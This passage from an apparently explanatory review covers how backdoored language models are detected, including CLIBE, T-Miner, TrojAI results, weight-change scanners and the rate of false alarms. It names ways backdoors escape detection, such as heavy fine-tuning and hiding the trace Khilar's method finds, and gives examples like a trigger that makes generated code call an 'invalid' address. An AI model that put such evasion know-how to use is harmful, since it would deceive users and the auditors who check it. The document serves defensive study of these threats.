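| RoBERTa-Large | Weight statistics | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weight statistics | 77% | 17% | 7% |

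Yan and colleagues ran their main tests on RoBERTa-Base, comparing the training settings for every combination of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. In 12 of these 18 cases, both light and heavy training made the backdoors harder to detect. The attacker loses very little accuracy on clean text, where the backdoored models stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model.

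Light and heavy training cause different problems for trigger inversion. After light training, the search can still find the trigger, but the model responds to it more weakly, so the loss may not be low enough to indicate a backdoor. After heavy training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so the gradient is nearly flat over a wide area around it and gives the search little guidance. The weight classifier works fairly well after light training in some cases because the weights don't change much. Heavy training moves the weights far from those of any model in the classifier's training collection.

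Yan and colleagues suggest adding heavily trained models to the collection. Much like adding a missing architecture, this would help only with the settings the defender thinks to include.

RoBERTa-Large was the same network in all three columns, yet the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. So if two groups of models differ in both architecture and training, a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to architecture alone. This also applies to T-Miner, because its original test models and the TrojAI models were trained differently. Yan's team didn't run T-Miner, so it is unclear how much the difference in training contributed to T-Miner's failure.

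A backdoor with a less reliable trigger can be almost as easy to detect. Reese and colleagues ran the round 15 detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their triggers worked too rarely. The typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

### Triggers without fixed words

Most of the detectors described so far look for words that trigger the backdoor. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a detector for transformers with "dynamic" backdoors, whose triggers have no fixed wording. The trigger may be a poetic style, a sentence structure or a continuation written by a language model.

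CLIBE changes the suspect model instead of its input. Using up to 80 ordinary texts that the model assigns to one class, it makes small changes to the weights of one attention layer until the model assigns them to another class. It then tests the altered model on other texts from the first class. A backdoored model already contains a mechanism that pushes texts strongly toward the attacker's target class, and a small change in the weights can activate it for almost any text. In a clean model, the change tends to work well on some texts and badly on others.

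To measure this, CLIBE takes the target class's score for each text and subtracts the highest score among the other classes. It then computes the entropy of these differences. Low entropy means the altered model treats nearly all the texts alike, and CLIBE flags a model as backdoored if the entropy is below 2.0. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

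In the main tests by Zeng's team on BERT and RoBERTa, CLIBE caught 900 of 960 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 33 of 960 clean ones. PICCOLO caught about a quarter of the backdoored models, and dynamic bound-scaling caught 38%. Zeng's team was testing its rivals' methods, but it gave each one the threshold that worked best for it while flagging no more than 10% of clean models.

In its developers' tests, PICCOLO was 92.5% accurate on BERT models trained on film-review sentences and carrying the Hidden Killer backdoor. Zeng's team found that it caught only 10% of such models. They argue that the result depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses, and estimate that a random choice has less than a 5% chance of leading PICCOLO to words that work on 80% of the sentences.

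CLIBE needs no labelled backdoored models, but its settings depend on the architecture. Zeng and colleagues used a few clean models to choose a different layer and limit on the weight changes for BERT and for RoBERTa.

### A scan of 49 public models

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. It flagged three, two of which scored about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on texts with style, structure and machine-written triggers.

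The third, a BERT model for detecting toxic comments, scored 1.1. It had more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the team reported it in 2024. It misclassified 96% of the test texts that had machine-written continuations. The team believes such text triggers a backdoor in the model. That is quite possible, but the test can't prove that anyone planted one, because a model might also learn this weakness from ordinary data. The team reported the model to Hugging Face, which suggested a discussion on its forum.

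Nobody knows how many of the other 46 models have backdoors, so the scan can't tell us how many CLIBE missed.

### How often an alarm is right

Backdoored models are probably much rarer in a public repository than in these tests, so a larger share of the alarms there will be false. If a share p of all models have backdoors, and a detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of clean models, then the chance that an alarm is correct is

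pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 model in 100 is backdoored, and a detector catches every backdoored model but wrongly flags 1.25% of clean ones, as T-Miner did in its developers' main test. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0125), or about 45%.

The last three columns of this table give the chance that an alarm is correct.

| Detector and test | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Half of models backdoored | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
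|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner, developers' main test | 100% | 1.25% | 99% | 45% | 7% |
| CLIBE, BERT and RoBERTa | 94% | 3.4% | 96% | 22% | 3% |
| T-Miner, TrojAI transformers | 13% | 4.4% | 75% | 3% | 0.3% |

The 45% is uncertain because T-Miner's false positive rate comes from only three errors in 240 clean models. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 3.6%. If 1 model in 100 is backdoored, the chance that an alarm is correct could therefore be between about 22% and 80%.

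The results of the Hugging Face scan are consistent with this calculation. At a false positive rate of 3.4%, CLIBE should wrongly flag one or two of 49 clean models, and two of the three models it flagged were probably clean.

An alarm can still be useful if it is easy to check. A method that produces a candidate trigger makes this easier because the defender can insert the candidate into real texts and see how the model responds, whereas a classifier's score alone provides nothing to test.

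### Scanners for text-generating models

A classifier can give only a few answers, but a backdoor in a text-generating model could make it produce insults, wrong sums or insecure code, so the defender must guess the harmful behaviour or find another sign of the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE to detect one known behaviour, in which a model produces toxic text when the prompt contains a trigger such as a person's name. Their version changes the suspect model's weights until its output becomes toxic on a few prompts, then measures how well the same change works on other prompts. It passes the output to a separate toxicity classifier as soft words, which T-Miner also uses to pass gradients through text.

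| Model | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Pythia, 125 million | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 100% | 0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 80% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the idea works on several families of small models without a separate generator or a labelled collection. But the test covers only one kind of harmful behaviour, and the defender has to know what it is. The soft words may also tie the toxicity classifier to the suspect model's vocabulary, as they tie T-Miner's generator.

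A model trained on poisoned examples may memorise some of them, so the method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) makes the suspect model generate text that leaks pieces of this data, which can include the trigger. Because the suspect model itself generates the text, the defender doesn't have to match a second network to its architecture. Khilar describes the leading method that runs the suspect model as trying 510 settings for generating text and looking for triggers that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

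In an April 2024 TrojAI round on large language models, the best entries from four teams ranked every test model correctly. Reese and colleagues tried these entries on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case the ranking was no better than guessing. There were only 12 such models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In an October 2024 round on large language models trained to follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6.

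### Finding a trigger in the change of weights

Linear weight classification and the adapter detectors examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, but they need labelled models to train on. Two papers from November 2026 examine the same kind of changes without labelled backdoored models.

Khilar measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its average μ and standard deviation σ over a few clean fine-tunes of the same model:

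z = (s − μ) / σ

In an invented example, one token has a score of 9.0, and its scores in clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 0.4. A second token scores 6.0, but its clean average is 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 5. The second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In one real model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

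Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers and on architectures it had never run on. It succeeded 14 times out of 14 on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which differ in several parts of their design. Results on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreed, but Khilar left them out of the count because the model had learned its task poorly. There is much less evidence on false alarms. In one check, the method flagged none of six clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%.

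The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the part of the network that makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can hide the trace without weakening the backdoor.

In Bulut's method, the language model that reads the summary of the weight change also gets a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. In the main experiment, the backdoor made generated code send web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The summary of one backdoored model showed that fine-tuning had made forms of "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this shift.

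The reviewer caught 40 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At these rates, if 1 model in 100 were backdoored, about 28% of its alarms would be correct. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the change of address, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. When the brief said that the change was intended, the reviewer flagged only one. This addresses a problem that most detectors ignore, which is that the owner may have asked for the hidden rule.

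The method was much less reliable on changes that Bulut had not designed the summary for. It caught 11 of 16 models that used a lookalike address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character. In the main test, a simple script that read the same page did almost as well as the language model. When given the summary of changed outputs instead, the language model caught 46 of the 47.

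Neither method needs a generator that matches the suspect model, so both avoid T-Miner's form of architecture mismatch. They still depend on the architecture in other ways:

| Method | Models tested | What the defender needs for a new base model |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M, GPT-2-medium, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Its original weights and about five clean fine-tunes |
| Bulut | Gemma 3 270M, with a small check on Gemma 3 1B | Its original weights, a set of clean fine-tunes, and a script that fits its layers |

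Khilar's results are stronger evidence than Bulut's that such a method can work on a new architecture, because Khilar's rule stayed the same across models, while Bulut tested only one model family. Bulut's reviewer caught all nine backdoored versions of the 1B model and flagged none of 27 clean ones, but moving to that model changed little about the network's design except its size.

Model size may be a harder problem. Khilar cites a test on poisoned adapters in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Khilar also says the new method's results don't extend much beyond a billion parameters.
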